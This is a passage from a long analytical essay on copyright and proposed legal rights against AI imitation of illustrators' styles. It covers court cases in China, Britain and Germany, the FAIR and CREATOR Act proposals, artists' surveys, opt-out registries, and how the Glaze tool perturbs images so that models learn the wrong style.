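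On 30 December 2024 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court also held the platform liable. According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), the court reasoned that the platform ought to have known that users were training infringing LoRAs and had done too little to prevent it. The case depended on pictures of Ultraman and on the platform's conduct, and neither court seems to have needed to decide whether the LoRA file was itself a copy.

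A Shanghai court came closer to answering that question on 3 November 2025, the day before Smith's judgment. A user named Li had trained and published a LoRA of Medusa, a character from the fantasy series *Fights Break Sphere*. Hogan Lovells' *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company* reports that the court found he had reproduced the character's original expression both in extracting the source material and in training, publishing and using the model. The court did not hold the platform liable. The platform had a complaints system and copyright clauses in its user agreement, and nobody had shown that it was at fault.

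Civitai and similar sites would much prefer the Shanghai result. The two rulings are compatible, though, because a platform that recommends content featuring a famous superhero can't easily claim it was unaware of that content.

Both cases are about characters, which copyright protects much more readily than a style. A platform's staff can see whether a picture shows Ultraman, but if a twin generates a picture of something the illustrator never drew, they have nothing to compare it with.

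### The illustrators' suit over Trik AI

In the Chinese case that directly concerns living artists, four illustrators sued the social media company Xiaohongshu, whose app is popular with artists, over Trik AI, an image generator that specialises in traditional Chinese styles. They say the defendants used their pictures without permission to train it. The Beijing Internet Court heard the case in June 2024 and does not appear to have published a judgment since.

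The illustrators' complaint is about training, so it does not depend on the theory that the model is a copy. But they have to prove that their pictures were in the training data, which only the developer can know for certain. A resemblance between Trik AI's pictures and their own is some evidence, but it might come from training on the work of another illustrator in the same traditional style.

Trik AI is a general model, not a twin of any of the four illustrators. Still, a ruling that training on their pictures infringed copyright would apply at least as strongly to someone who trained a model on one illustrator's work alone, and that person would find it hard to deny having used her work.

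### Thirty pictures and no copies

Suppose a hobbyist trains a LoRA on thirty pictures by a living illustrator, who owns the copyright in all of them, and uploads the file to a sharing site under the illustrator's name. The LoRA imitates her style well, but even an expert with plenty of time cannot extract any of the pictures from it.

Under Smith's ruling, the file is lawful to import and share in Britain because it has never contained a copy. The ruling does not cover the training. If the hobbyist trained the file at home in Leeds, he stored thirty complete pictures on his computer, and the illustrator could sue him over those copies unless an exception applied. Getty had to drop this claim because no training in its case had taken place in Britain. If the hobbyist rented a computer in another country, as people who train LoRAs often do, the illustrator might have to sue there.

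Getty's appeal could give her more than any of the other approaches. If the Court of Appeal accepts that weights can be an infringing copy merely because someone copied pictures to make them, the LoRA could infringe even though it reproduces nothing. The site could then be liable for distributing the file once it had reason to know how the hobbyist made it. The hobbyist could also be liable, even if he charged nothing, because the Act covers free distribution on a scale that harms the copyright owner. People who downloaded the LoRA for private use at home would not be liable for importing it.

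In Munich, the file would not be a reproduction, since nobody can recover a picture from it. The illustrator would have to rely on the court's view that the mining exception does not cover copies made during training. The court took that view in a case where the lyrics had stayed in the model, and it might be more lenient about temporary copies that leave nothing behind. *GEMA v. Suno* suggests that the court will rule against training as such, but Suno had bypassed technical restrictions to get the songs, whereas anyone can open the illustrator's portfolio page. The court could also hear a complaint about training in the United States because of a law on collecting societies, which may not help an illustrator suing on her own.

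The Hangzhou approach would give her very little against the site. The platform there was liable for helping users publish pictures of Ultraman, and here there is no infringing picture. She would do better to sue the hobbyist and cite the Medusa ruling, in which the court counted copying at the training stage against the user. But Li's model was for drawing Medusa, and the court found that the character's protected expression was present in everything he did with it. A court could treat a LoRA differently if it had kept only an illustrator's style.

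All of this assumes that the LoRA contains no copies, which could be hard to prove in court. Thirty pictures by one person are a small and uniform training set, which makes memorisation more likely. If an expert recovered even one of them, the illustrator could argue in London that the file had contained a copy, and in Munich she would have a case much like GEMA's.

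## Proposals for a legal right against imitation

If an illustrator's virtual twin contains no copies of her pictures, she has little to sue over apart from its training. Legislators could give her a new right against imitation itself, but they have been much more willing to create such rights for faces and voices than for styles.

### The Copyright Office on faces, voices and styles

The U.S. Copyright Office's July 2024 report on digital replicas concludes that the United States needs a federal law against unauthorised replicas. The report opens with the song "Heart on My Sleeve", which drew more than fifteen million views on social media in April 2023. Somebody had used AI to generate vocals that sounded like Drake and The Weeknd, without either singer's knowledge.

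The law the Office recommends would protect everyone, famous or not, for at least their lifetime. It would cover only replicas so realistic that people have trouble telling them from the real person. Making a replica would remain lawful, but distributing one would be unlawful if the distributor knew that it imitated a particular person who had not agreed to it. This would apply even if the distributor made no money, because the harm is often personal. People could license their replicas, but the Office opposes letting them sign away the whole right.

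Artists had told the Office about a similar problem with style. The anonymous artist who reported Kelly McKernan's search results wrote that artists were "competing with a distorted version of themselves". The Office took these complaints seriously but still left style out of its proposal, and some of its reasons are better than others.

The weakest objection to protecting style is that it would conflict with the idea–expression distinction. That is a reason to keep style out of copyright, but the Copyright Office was proposing a separate right, and copyright doesn't protect a face or a voice either.

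Its point about definition is much better. A court can compare a replica with the person, but an artist's style is hard to describe apart from particular works. Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had also argued that later artists need to be free to build on existing styles. Hardly any painter has worked without borrowing from other painters, while singers don't need to borrow Drake's voice to have a career.

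The Office also thought that existing law, including passing off, unfair competition and publicity rights, might be enough, and said it might reconsider if these proved inadequate. Most of these laws depend on deception or the use of a name, so they offer little protection against an imitation that its seller labels honestly. They are also largely untested against AI, since the false endorsement claims in *Andersen v. Stability AI* remain undecided.

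### Adobe's FAIR Act

A year before the Office declined to recommend such a right, Adobe had asked Congress to create one. In the *Written Testimony of Dana Rao* (2023), the company's general counsel told a Senate subcommittee that artists should be able to sue anyone who intentionally and commercially impersonates their work with AI tools. The law would provide statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of the artist's losses. An illustrator would need them because she can rarely show that a particular client would otherwise have hired her. That September, Adobe's blog post *The FAIR Act* (2023) named the proposal the Federal Anti-Impersonation Right.

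Rao, quoted in The Fashion Law, said the right would still allow someone to build on an artist's style "in a unique way" and sell the result in their own name. Rao contrasted this with typing an artist's name into a prompt and passing off the output for profit. According to McKay in *Adobe Proposes New FAIR Act to Protect Artists in Age of AI*, accidental likeness would not violate the right, nor would likeness to an artist whose work the user did not know.

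Under the FAIR Act, Leo, the imaginary painter who spent many hours learning Frida's shadows and sunsets, would not be liable because he painted by hand. Ogbogu Kalu would probably not be liable either, because he gave away his model of Hollie Mengert's style. The person who asked for a flower made of fire "by artgerm" and got something very close to Jessica Jenney's orchids would owe Jenney nothing under the Act, even if he sold the picture, because he didn't intend to imitate her. She might have a copyright claim, since copyright infringement doesn't require intent.

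People who typed Greg Rutkowski's name only to get a better-looking dragon, and then sold the dragon, are harder to place.

McKay points out that intent may be hard to prove. An artist can't normally see the prompts other people type, and a law that depended on them might push companies to store every user's prompts. This is less of a problem with virtual twins, because when someone collects thirty pictures by one illustrator to train a model, the collection is itself evidence of intent.

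Adobe also had commercial reasons to favor its own proposal. Meyer (2023), in *Adobe wants victims of GenAI impersonation to sue the impersonator*, notes that it would benefit Adobe and similar companies by directing lawsuits at the impersonator rather than the seller of the tool. Rao told the senators that training a model would typically count as a transformative use, and that Adobe was testing a service in which people would pay to make pictures in the style of a consenting artist. This licensed virtual twin would be worth more if the law forbade unlicensed ones. But the right could also earn money for illustrators, so Adobe's interest is a weak argument against the proposal.

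### The CREATOR Act

On 2 June 2026 Beth Van Duyne, a Texas Republican, and two Democrats introduced a bill along these lines, the *CREATOR Act* (2026), in the U.S. Congress. Adobe is championing it, according to Axios' *Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft* (2026).

The bill would give visual artists a right against "stylistic impersonation". A picture counts if it meets two conditions:

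1. Someone made all or a material part of it with an AI system that was configured, prompted, marketed or otherwise designed to emulate the visual characteristics that the public associates with an artist.
2. It reproduces a combination of those characteristics in a way likely to mislead a reasonable viewer about its source or approval, "or to affect the commercial market" for the artist's work.

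The last clause goes well beyond ordinary impersonation because it doesn't require anyone to be fooled. An imitation honestly labelled as one would qualify if it was likely to affect the artist's sales, even by increasing them.

The bill is also broader than its main supporter suggests. Adobe's *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* (2026) says the bill does not restrict fan work. The exclusions cover parody, teaching, news reporting and several other uses, but they do not mention fan work. The bill also applies to public distribution as well as sale, so a fan who knowingly posted a free AI picture in an illustrator's style could be liable if a court found that such pictures affected the illustrator's market.

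Under this bill, a court could award $10,000 to $100,000 for each picture that a commercial seller intentionally exploited, and up to $150,000 for wilful targeting. At the advertised prices, Matt Round's 256 GANksy pictures brought in £32,896. If an American court treated a similar set as impersonations, the smallest statutory award would be $2.56 million (256 × $10,000).

Companies that make general image generators would be liable under the bill only if they both configured a system to imitate a specific artist and expressly marketed that ability, so refusals like OpenAI's would remain voluntary. Artists could not sue under the bill over training alone, but it would not affect their copyright claims. The bill covers only still images, so it would not apply to an animated film in Hayao Miyazaki's style.

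The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee and gained a few more sponsors in June, including the California Democrat Ro Khanna, according to PolicyRisk. It does not seem to have got any further by early December.

### Laws on likeness

Legislators elsewhere have concentrated on the face and voice, and the measures that have advanced furthest would do little for a painter.

| Law or proposal | What it protects | A painter's style? | Latest known step |
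|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act, Tennessee | Name, photograph, voice and likeness | No | In force since 1 July 2024 |
| NO FAKES Act, US | Voice and visual likeness | No | Blocked on the Senate floor on 30 September 2026 |
| Danish copyright amendment | Face, voice and other personal characteristics; performances | No | Government proposal of 2025, with a start first planned for 31 March 2026 |
| British government plans | Possibly voice and appearance | No | Consultation from December 2024 to February 2025 |
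| CREATOR Act, US | A visual artist's style, against AI imitation | Yes | In a House committee since June 2026 |

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act) updated a state law on names and likenesses, partly to protect musicians from voice clones. It treats a simulated voice like a real one. It also allows claims over software whose primary purpose is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without permission. That rule could apply to a LoRA that generates Mengert's face, but not to one that only imitates her style.

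The *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would do something similar nationally. It defines a digital replica as a "highly realistic electronic representation" that people can readily identify as someone's voice or visual likeness. This definition does not cover a painting in Rutkowski's style, which is neither a voice nor a visual likeness. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office reported in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026) that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. On 30 September, Ted Cruz, a Republican like Blackburn, blocked it alone, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

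Like Cruz, the EFF opposes the bill. In *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) presents the EFF's argument that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas. If the worry about censorship is justified for faces, it should be greater for styles, which are much harder to recognise reliably.

Denmark's proposal attracted attention because it would put protection for ordinary people's faces and voices into the copyright act. Under the government's 2025 version, people could object to realistic digital imitations of themselves, and performers to imitations of their performances. Both protections would last until 50 years after the person's death. Parody and satire would generally remain lawful. The proposal would protect a painter's face like anyone else's, but not her paintings, because it does not treat painting as a performance.

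Britain has no general right of publicity. In its consultation on copyright and AI, the government asked whether existing law dealt adequately with digital replicas, meaning realistic copies of a person's voice or appearance, and noted calls for a new personality right. Even a fairly generous law against such replicas would not cover an artist's style.

### Should artists have a right in their style?

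The argument for a legal right against imitation starts with how quickly AI can copy a style. Copyright does not protect style, which was tolerable when an imitator needed years of practice and then days for each picture. At that pace, an imitator could never have flooded the market for an artist's work, but a fine-tuned model could. Adobe argues that imitation on this scale is fundamentally different from traditional influence.

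An opponent can answer that cheaper competition is not in itself a wrong. Photography took much of the work of portrait painters, and few people think the painters should have been able to forbid it. But photographers did not need the painters' portraits to build their cameras, whereas a twin of Mengert competes with her after being trained on her own illustrations. This is a good reply, though it supports a rule about training better than a rule about style, and the CREATOR Act does not regulate training.

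Supporters have a stronger case when a company uses an artist's name as a product feature. A company that advertises pictures in a living illustrator's style is telling customers that they are paying for her style, so a court would not have to guess whose style it is or whether the resemblance was accidental. Laws on the use of names already cover some of these cases, but false endorsement depends on confusion, and a plain label such as "AI picture in the style of" may not confuse anyone.

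Adobe's own example of the problem is Fabiola Lara, an illustrator in Philadelphia. An AI platform generated imitations of her work without asking her permission, then approached her with them to show off its technology. It is unclear how the bill would help her unless the platform also published the pictures or marketed a product for making them.

One objection to these proposals is that artists share and inherit styles. Software designed to recognise style regularly confused Monet with Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau. If Monet had owned his style, the other two might have needed his permission to use it. The CREATOR Act covers only AI pictures aimed at imitating a particular artist, so it would not restrict painting by hand. It also excludes genres, movements and "commonly used visual styles".

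The drafting is loose, though. The same sentence excludes "artistic methods that are not publicly associated" with an artist's work, so a method with one well-known living practitioner might become that person's property, at least where AI is involved. It is also unclear whether the condition applies to the whole list, but it probably doesn't, because a later section excludes genres and movements without it. If it did, pointillism might not be excluded, because the public associates it with Georges Seurat.

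Critics also doubt that anyone can define the limits of a style. The law professor James Grimmelmann told Politico, in a report that the blogger Currier reposted, that there is "a lot of ambiguity about what we mean" by "style". Van Duyne told Axios that artists would not need to register a style, because an ordinary observer could tell when someone was imitating it. But untrained people did poorly when researchers asked them to match pictures by the same artist.

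Courts already apply vague tests, however, such as substantial similarity in copyright. Sobel concedes that stylistic similarity is hard to adjudicate but argues that it can still be infringement. A defendant who names the artist in a prompt or advertisement has also settled the hardest part of the question, which is whose style it is.

That helps much less when an online service has to decide whether to take a picture down. Under the bill, a complaint must identify the artist and the picture and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. It doesn't have to include any of the artist's work or specify which characteristics the picture reproduces. A platform that wants to keep its legal protection will usually remove the picture first. The user can object, and the platform may restore it after 10 to 14 business days if nobody sues. A knowingly false complaint would cost the sender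 at least $5,000, which should deter some abuse. Still, an illustrator who uses AI and whose style resembles a famous artist's could have her best-selling print taken down for the two weeks before Christmas.

Geddes (2026), in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, warns against stretching copyright to solve the problem. Whether a defendant copied enough of a work is essentially a question of fact, and Geddes thinks judges would corrupt it by letting disapproval of free-riding influence their answer. An earlier draft by Geddes separates artists' interest in disclaiming pictures that other people make in their style from their interest in being credited when other people train models on their work. A right to accurate attribution would be easier to define than a right in style, but it would not have satisfied Mengert, who would have refused permission for the model.

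### Who would own the right

The art lawyer Irina Tarsis calls the CREATOR Act "artist-friendly", according to Creative Lives in Progress' *Will the CREATOR Act protect artists from AI theft?* The Act's ownership rules may be less friendly to artists, because an artist could assign the right against imitation to a company. Clients who already require illustrators to hand over their copyrights could ask for this right too.

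If the wildlife painter who sold the copyright in one painting of a cardinal and then painted another had also assigned his style right, the buyer could have stopped him from selling pictures made with an AI model of his own work, though not from painting birds by hand. David Salle might want to sell such pictures. The right would last ten years after an artist's death, and its owner could renew it for five years at a time, up to eight times. That would allow a maximum of 50 years, so a company could control an illustrator's style for longer than she had worked in it.

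Supporters can reply that illustrators already sell valuable rights, and that a right nobody can sell is worth less to an artist who needs money. The Copyright Office's proposed rule for replicas would meet most of that concern by letting people license their rights but not sign them away. Applied to style, the rule would keep a client from permanently acquiring an artist's style through one contract she hadn't read carefully, and it wouldn't weaken her claims against strangers.

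### A name on a website

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on a living illustrator's work and sells the resulting prints on a website that names her and advertises them as AI art in her style. When she complains, the company removes only her name from the website and keeps selling the same prints, from the same model, at the same prices.

The likeness laws mostly don't apply at either stage, because the prints don't show her face. The ELVIS Act is a partial exception because it protects names, so it might give her a claim in Tennessee over the advertising until her name was removed. False endorsement and passing off work in much the same way, but she could still pursue either after that if buyers recognised the look and assumed she was involved. Removing her name would not affect any copyright claim over the training.

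The FAIR Act, as Rao described it, would treat both versions of the website alike, because deleting a word afterwards does not change the fact that the company intentionally imitated the artist for money. She could use the old advertisement as proof of intent.

Under the CREATOR Act she would probably still win her case over the prints. She could show that the company configured the model to imitate her, which the bill accepts as evidence of intentional design even without advertising. But the company must also have known that it was impersonating a "specifically identified" artist. The bill defines this as one whose name or characteristics someone has expressly referred to in the system's prompts, configuration, marketing or operation, or in promoting the output. If the company's hidden prompts still contain her name, that is easy to show. If they contain an invented word, like the ones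 in the *Opt-In Art* experiment, its lawyers could argue that nothing refers to her any more. She would answer that the old advertisement referred to her and that the model has not changed.

A second company that had never used the artist's name would be in a stronger position, even if it sold identical prints. She would have to obtain its training folder or its prompts, and under the bill, resemblance alone is not evidence that a system was trained on her work.

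The result could also change if the first company sold access to the model instead of prints. The bill makes the seller of such a product liable only if it also promotes the product as able to imitate the artist. If the company removed her name and any other reference to her from its advertising, it might avoid liability, and she would have to pursue its customers one at a time. Tennessee's rule for voice-cloning software depends on the software's primary purpose, not on how it is advertised. A style right based on that rule would still apply to the company after it removed her name.

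## What artists' organisations ask for, and how artists refuse

The organisations that represent illustrators have mostly asked for control over training rather than a right in style, although such a right would help the illustrator whose name the company removed from its website. They want developers to ask before using an artist's pictures, pay for them and disclose which ones they used. They cite imitation of style mainly as a reason for these demands.

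### Permission, payment and disclosure

Four British organisations issued a joint statement in October 2025: the Association of Illustrators, the Association of Photographers, and two bodies that collect money for artists, DACS (the Design and Artists Copyright Society) and PICSEL. Together they represent more than 100,000 visual artists, according to *Artists should receive retrospective payments for works used to train AI* (Ware, 2025). They called for disclosure of training data, fair licences, an end to unauthorised scraping (the automated copying of material from websites) and settlements for past use. Settlements matter to artists like Greg Rutkowski because a rule about future training would not affect the models that people have been prompting with his name since 2022.

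DACS also wants artists to approve any use of their work in training, and proposes blanket licences run by "trusted brokers such as DACS", as its chief executive told The Independent. Under a blanket licence, a developer pays one fee to use the work of everyone a collecting society represents. This would suit a company that needs millions of pictures, but not an artist with a virtual twin. If a developer paid £10 million a year and a society divided it equally among 100,000 artists, each would get £100. An illustrator might accept that for her tiny contribution to a general model, but it would be a very poor price for a model that can do her commissions.

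In the United States, the Graphic Artists Guild asks for credit, consent and compensation in *Graphic Artists Guild Position on AI Image Generative Technologies* (Hinkle, 2023). It opposes declaring all machine learning fair use. It also objects that prompts let people get pictures that seem to be by a recognisable artist without commissioning that artist, which it says raises "grave ethical concerns". In February 2026, the Guild endorsed a Senate bill on reporting by AI developers (Graphic Artists Guild, 2026).

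The Concept Art Association, another American group, co-sponsored a California bill on training-data transparency, according to Igelsrud (2025), in *ARTISTS HAVE A BILL IN CA (AB-412) & WE NEED YOUR HELP!!!*. It has also hired a lawyer to draft standard terms for artists' contracts. Artists may need these terms because a studio could fine-tune a model on the style or designs they develop during a project, as Perkins Coie's *Why Studios Training AI on Artist Work Has Risks* explains. The result would often be a virtual twin made by the artist's own employer. An artist can't rely on copyright if the studio owns it, but a contract can still protect them if they have enough bargaining power to get the terms accepted.

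The European Guild for AI Regulation (EGAIR) wants an opt-in rule, under which developers may use a work only after getting permission. In *Sign the manifesto*, it demands that companies either produce their own training material or license it under contracts agreed beforehand. The group started in Italy among people who work in comics, and EGAIR (2024) told the Italian parliament that it represents more than 100,000 creatives. Its petition has about 11,400 signatures, so the 100,000 figure presumably counts the members of associations that belong to EGAIR.

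CISAC is an international confederation of societies that collect royalties for authors and composers. It had 225 member societies when its council for the visual arts passed a resolution on AI, *Protecting visual artists' rights in the age of AI* (2023). The declaration that CISAC (2026) presented in Paris calls for transparency, licensing and fair remuneration, and stresses the role of collective management. CISAC's members provide that management, which is a reason to examine the details of any licence they propose but hardly a reason to dismiss it, since few illustrators could negotiate with Google alone.

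American collecting societies have asked for more control than a licence usually gives. Artists Rights Society's *Code of Conduct for Artificial Intelligence Developers* (2024) says artists should be able to revoke an opt-in at any time. A developer can honour a revocation fairly easily with a dataset, but not with a model it has already trained.

None of these demands would directly stop someone from imitating a style without using the artist's pictures. The organisations may have avoided asking for a right in style because it could be used against their own members. Illustrators constantly borrow from one another, and clients often ask them to work in an established manner. A rule about AI training, by contrast, would affect almost no one who draws by hand.

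### What the surveys measured

The most detailed British survey of visual artists' opinions comes from DACS. It collected 1,000 responses in 2023 through its mailing list and social media, and 69% of respondents were worried about AI imitating their style, according to DJS Research's *Almost nine in ten artists want the UK government to bring in* (2024). DACS's *New survey shows 89% of UK artists want the Government to better* reports that 74% of those who answered were concerned about AI training on their work, 95% thought developers should ask them first, 94% wanted payment and 84% would sign up for a paid licensing scheme.

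Since 95% of respondents want to be asked and only 74% are concerned, at least 21% want to be asked even though they are not concerned. At least 79% want to be asked and would also sign up for a licence (95 + 84 − 100), so most respondents were evidently open to an agreement.

People on a copyright society's mailing list probably care more about copyright than most artists do, and those who are angry about AI are more likely to respond. But the majorities for opt-in and payment were so large that a more representative sample would have to be very different to reverse them. *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024), a survey of 459 artists, also found that most favoured disclosing which works were used to train a model.

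Self-selection matters much more when a survey measures harm. The Association of Photographers reported in January 2026 that 58% of respondents had lost work to generative AI. About 600 of its roughly 3,000 members had replied, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), so about 348 photographers reported losing work. If none of the other 2,400 members had lost work, the figure for the whole membership would be 11.6%, and if all of them had, it would be 91.6%. The true figure is presumably far from both extremes, but the survey can't narrow the range much. The same respondents reported a 10% rise in income over the year.

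The photographers' figure reappears in *Brave New World?*, a report by the Association of Illustrators, the Association of Photographers and other members of Britain's Creators' Rights Alliance. Creative Boom describes the report in an article of the same name, and a Particle News summary says that nearly a third of illustrators had lost commissions or projects and that 99% of members surveyed said developers had scraped their work without consent. In most cases this claim of scraping can only be a belief, since the organisations themselves complain that companies won't disclose what they used, but it may well be correct for anyone with a long-standing public portfolio.

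A survey that the Association of Illustrators opened in 2026 may provide better evidence on illustrators. But its invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, lists reduced fees, style imitation and unauthorised use of work, so it will tend to attract people who have experienced these problems.

### Artists who want fewer restrictions

The Graphic Artists Guild's *AI Art Generators* acknowledges "a division within our community" between members who oppose any use of image generators and others who use them as a tool.

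Creative Commons published an open letter from a group of artists who work with generative AI. They write that the tools open art to people who are disabled or who lack money or the right social connections, and let other artists pioneer new media. They object to critics who describe their work as typing prompts or as theft. They also say they are not interested in uses that "exploitatively replicate existing works". They are defending their own access to general models, and a reader could agree with the whole letter and still think that Ogbogu Kalu should have asked Mengert for permission.

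Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of free copyright licences, has its own objections to tighter rules. Its submission to a European Commission consultation, *Key Issues* (2026), argues that legal uncertainty is holding back public-interest research and AI. It wants a broader exception for research. It rejects a right to remuneration and prefers a levy that would pay into a general fund for openly available information. Such a fund would not pay an illustrator for her own pictures. Creative Commons does agree with many artists' groups that developers should be more transparent and that the present opt-out tools work badly.

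*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief for the Lisbon Council that Meta paid for, makes an economic case against opt-in rules. Biga acknowledges that easier access to training data means smaller direct benefits for its owners, and asks whether protecting creators is worth giving up some of the economic gain from AI. Biga adds that copyright still applies to a model's output, so creators keep their rights there. This is true of copied pictures, but it offers little help to an artist with a virtual twin, because output that copies only her style usually doesn't infringe.

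### Does a model learn as a student does?

The writers of the open letter point out that all artists build on earlier ideas, genres and concepts. Supporters of AI training often develop this into an argument about students:

1. A student may look at any picture on public display and learn from it, without asking or paying.
2. What she learns is mostly technique and style, which copyright leaves free for everyone.
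3. A model also learns general patterns from pictures and uses them to make new ones.
4. So a model's developer needs no more permission than the student does.

The third step is roughly right about most pictures in a large training set, though models do memorise some. The first step is weaker than it looks, because a student may look at pictures freely but has no general right to copy them, and a developer has to copy every picture before training can begin. A defender can answer that students also make copies, in sketchbooks and folders of reference pictures, and nobody sues them.

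Nobody sues students for learning an illustrator's style, partly because it makes so little difference. Each student becomes one more illustrator, who can work only so many hours a day and has to charge enough to live on. Artists' organisations reply that AI models differ in scale, speed and their capacity to substitute for the artist. *Glaze*, a 2023 paper by the computer scientists Shan, Cryan and colleagues at the University of Chicago, reports that fine-tuning a model on one artist took an average of 18.3 minutes on an old consumer graphics card, whereas the artist had trained for years. It also cites a figure of 275,000 pictures a day for Midjourney in September 2022, or about three a second.

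CISAC (2025) makes the substitution argument most directly, objecting that AI output competes with "the very works they have been trained on" and takes revenue from human artists. Former students also compete with their teachers, but customs about learning from other people's work developed among people who learned slowly and mostly went on to develop their own styles. If a student could learn any illustrator's style in 20 minutes and then work for thousands of clients at once for almost nothing, illustrators would probably have demanded rules about students long ago.

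Comparing a model to a student is a fairly good defence of Stable Diffusion but a weak one of the model that Kalu trained on Mengert's work. A general model like Stable Diffusion is trained on billions of pictures by an enormous number of people, so no one artist is its teacher. A virtual twin is like a student who only ever studies one living artist. Teachers do set the study of a single artist as an exercise, but they would think it odd for a student to make a career of it.

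One participant in the survey by Shan and colleagues said that if companies asked artists and paid them, "I would have no problem." The researchers found this view surprisingly common, with many of the artists objecting less to AI art itself than to training on their work without permission or payment.

### How an opt-out works

Under an opt-out rule, anyone may use a work until its owner objects. The European Union adopted one in 2019. Article 4 of its copyright directive, which W3C (2025) reproduces, permits copying of lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has reserved them "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations. (In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich court accepted that the exception can cover copies made while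 assembling a training dataset, but not works that the model has memorised. A developer may therefore need permission for those even if nobody opted out.)

The usual way to make a reservation is with a text file called robots.txt, placed at the top level of a website. It names crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, and lists the parts of the site they should avoid, but it doesn't block them. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that most AI crawlers run by big companies obeyed the file, while most of those that fetch pages for AI assistants did not. Very few of the artists surveyed for the paper had heard of robots.txt.

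On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI backed a simpler version, in which a few lines in the file would tell all crawlers not to collect material for AI training. Site owners would no longer have to keep adding new crawlers by name. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the companies have promised to support it by 2027. It is not an official internet standard, though Cooper thinks it may become a standard in practice because the companies are so large. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) stresses that it is also voluntary.

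A robots.txt file covers only the website it sits on, which is a serious weakness for illustrators. Suppose an illustrator has 30 pictures on her own site, and clients, fans and social networks have posted each picture at an average of four other addresses. Her file then covers only 30 of the 150 addresses where her pictures appear, or 20%. A developer could obey it and still collect every picture. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* makes this the main objection to the whole approach. An artist who posts only on Instagram or ArtStation has no file of her own to edit and depends on the platform's decision.

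A registry is meant to solve this by recording the picture instead of the website. The American company Spawning ran the best-known one. On its website, Have I Been Trained, artists could search LAION's dataset and add their own pictures to a Do Not Train Registry, as Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* explains. Artists had to search because the dataset doesn't record who made each picture, according to Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping*.

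The registry applied only to future datasets, and developers had to choose to consult it. It also depended on one small company, Spawning. *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (Keller, 2026) reports that Spawning apparently stopped operating in summer 2025, and that the registry and a related file format, ai.txt, were discontinued. A catalogue entry, *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, lists a new feature on Have I Been Trained in September 2025, so the search site may have lasted longer. Artists who marked their pictures can't count on any developer reading the list now.

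A public registry would be less likely to disappear. *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) reports that a European Commission study found one technically feasible and proposed a pilot. Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* describes how it could identify pictures by fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the image. A fingerprint would still be recognisable if the picture were renamed, converted to another format or copied with tiny changes, so one entry could cover many of the 150 addresses. Heavily altered copies would not be recognised. Creative Commons also supports an EU registry, which would improve on the thirteen separate techniques that IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* says publishers now have to choose from.

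Even a perfect registry would only keep pictures out of future datasets and would not change models that are already trained. It would also do little to prevent virtual twins. Kalu needed only 32 pictures and didn't need a crawler to collect them, and someone who saves pictures from a portfolio by hand will never open robots.txt. In the EU, the reservation might still have legal force against that person, because without the exception the copies would probably need permission. To enforce it, though, the artist would first have to find out who made the model.

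Objections like these have had some effect in Britain. In December 2024 the government said it favoured an exception with an opt-out, and respondents to its consultation said that opting out at scale would be impossible for individual creators. The government has since shelved the plan, according to Pinsent Masons. Visual Artists Ireland urges its members to use existing opt-outs but calls paid opt-in the ideal long-term solution.

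### Glaze

Artists have also refused in ways that don't depend on developers' cooperation. In late 2022 they filled ArtStation with anti-AI images for several weeks, until the site banned them, and in 2025 thousands protested against an auction of AI art at Christie's. More than 80% of the artists who commented to Shan and colleagues had already put watermarks on their pictures or posted them at low resolution. Neither does much to hide a style, so the researchers built a free program called Glaze, which makes barely visible changes to a picture before the artist posts it. A model that trains on the changed picture learns the wrong style.

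Glaze exploits a difference between how people and models see. An image model doesn't work directly with colours. A part of it called a feature extractor first turns the picture into a list of numbers, or features, and a small change in the colours can cause a large change in these. Earlier tools of this kind, designed to protect faces, moved all the features at once. That wasted most of the permitted change on things like the position of a tree, which an artist has no need to hide. Glaze concentrates on style in three steps:

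1. It picks a target style that is clearly different from the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's for a realist.
2. It makes a temporary copy of the picture in that style, with the same subject and layout.
3. It searches for a small change to the original that brings its features as close as possible to those of the temporary copy.

Because the two versions show the same subject, nearly all the difference between their features comes from style. The search in the third step minimises

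$$\lVert \Phi(\Omega(x,T)) - \Phi(x+\delta)\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\max(\mathrm{LPIPS}(\delta)-p,\;0)$$

Here *x* is the original picture, *δ* is the change, *T* is the target style, *Ω(x,T)* is the temporary copy and *Φ* is the feature extractor. The first term is the remaining distance between the features. LPIPS estimates how noticeable the change is to a person, and *p* is the limit, normally 0.05. The second term adds no penalty for a change that scores 0.04, and a penalty of 0.02 times *α* for one that scores 0.07.

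A simplified example shows what this does to training. Suppose that one feature measures roughness of brushwork, that an artist's pictures score 0.2, and that Glaze makes them look like 0.6 to the model. A model trained only on glazed pictures learns a value of about 0.6 and paints far too roughly. If only a quarter of the pictures are glazed, the average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is much closer to her real style. (A real model has thousands of features and does not simply average them.)

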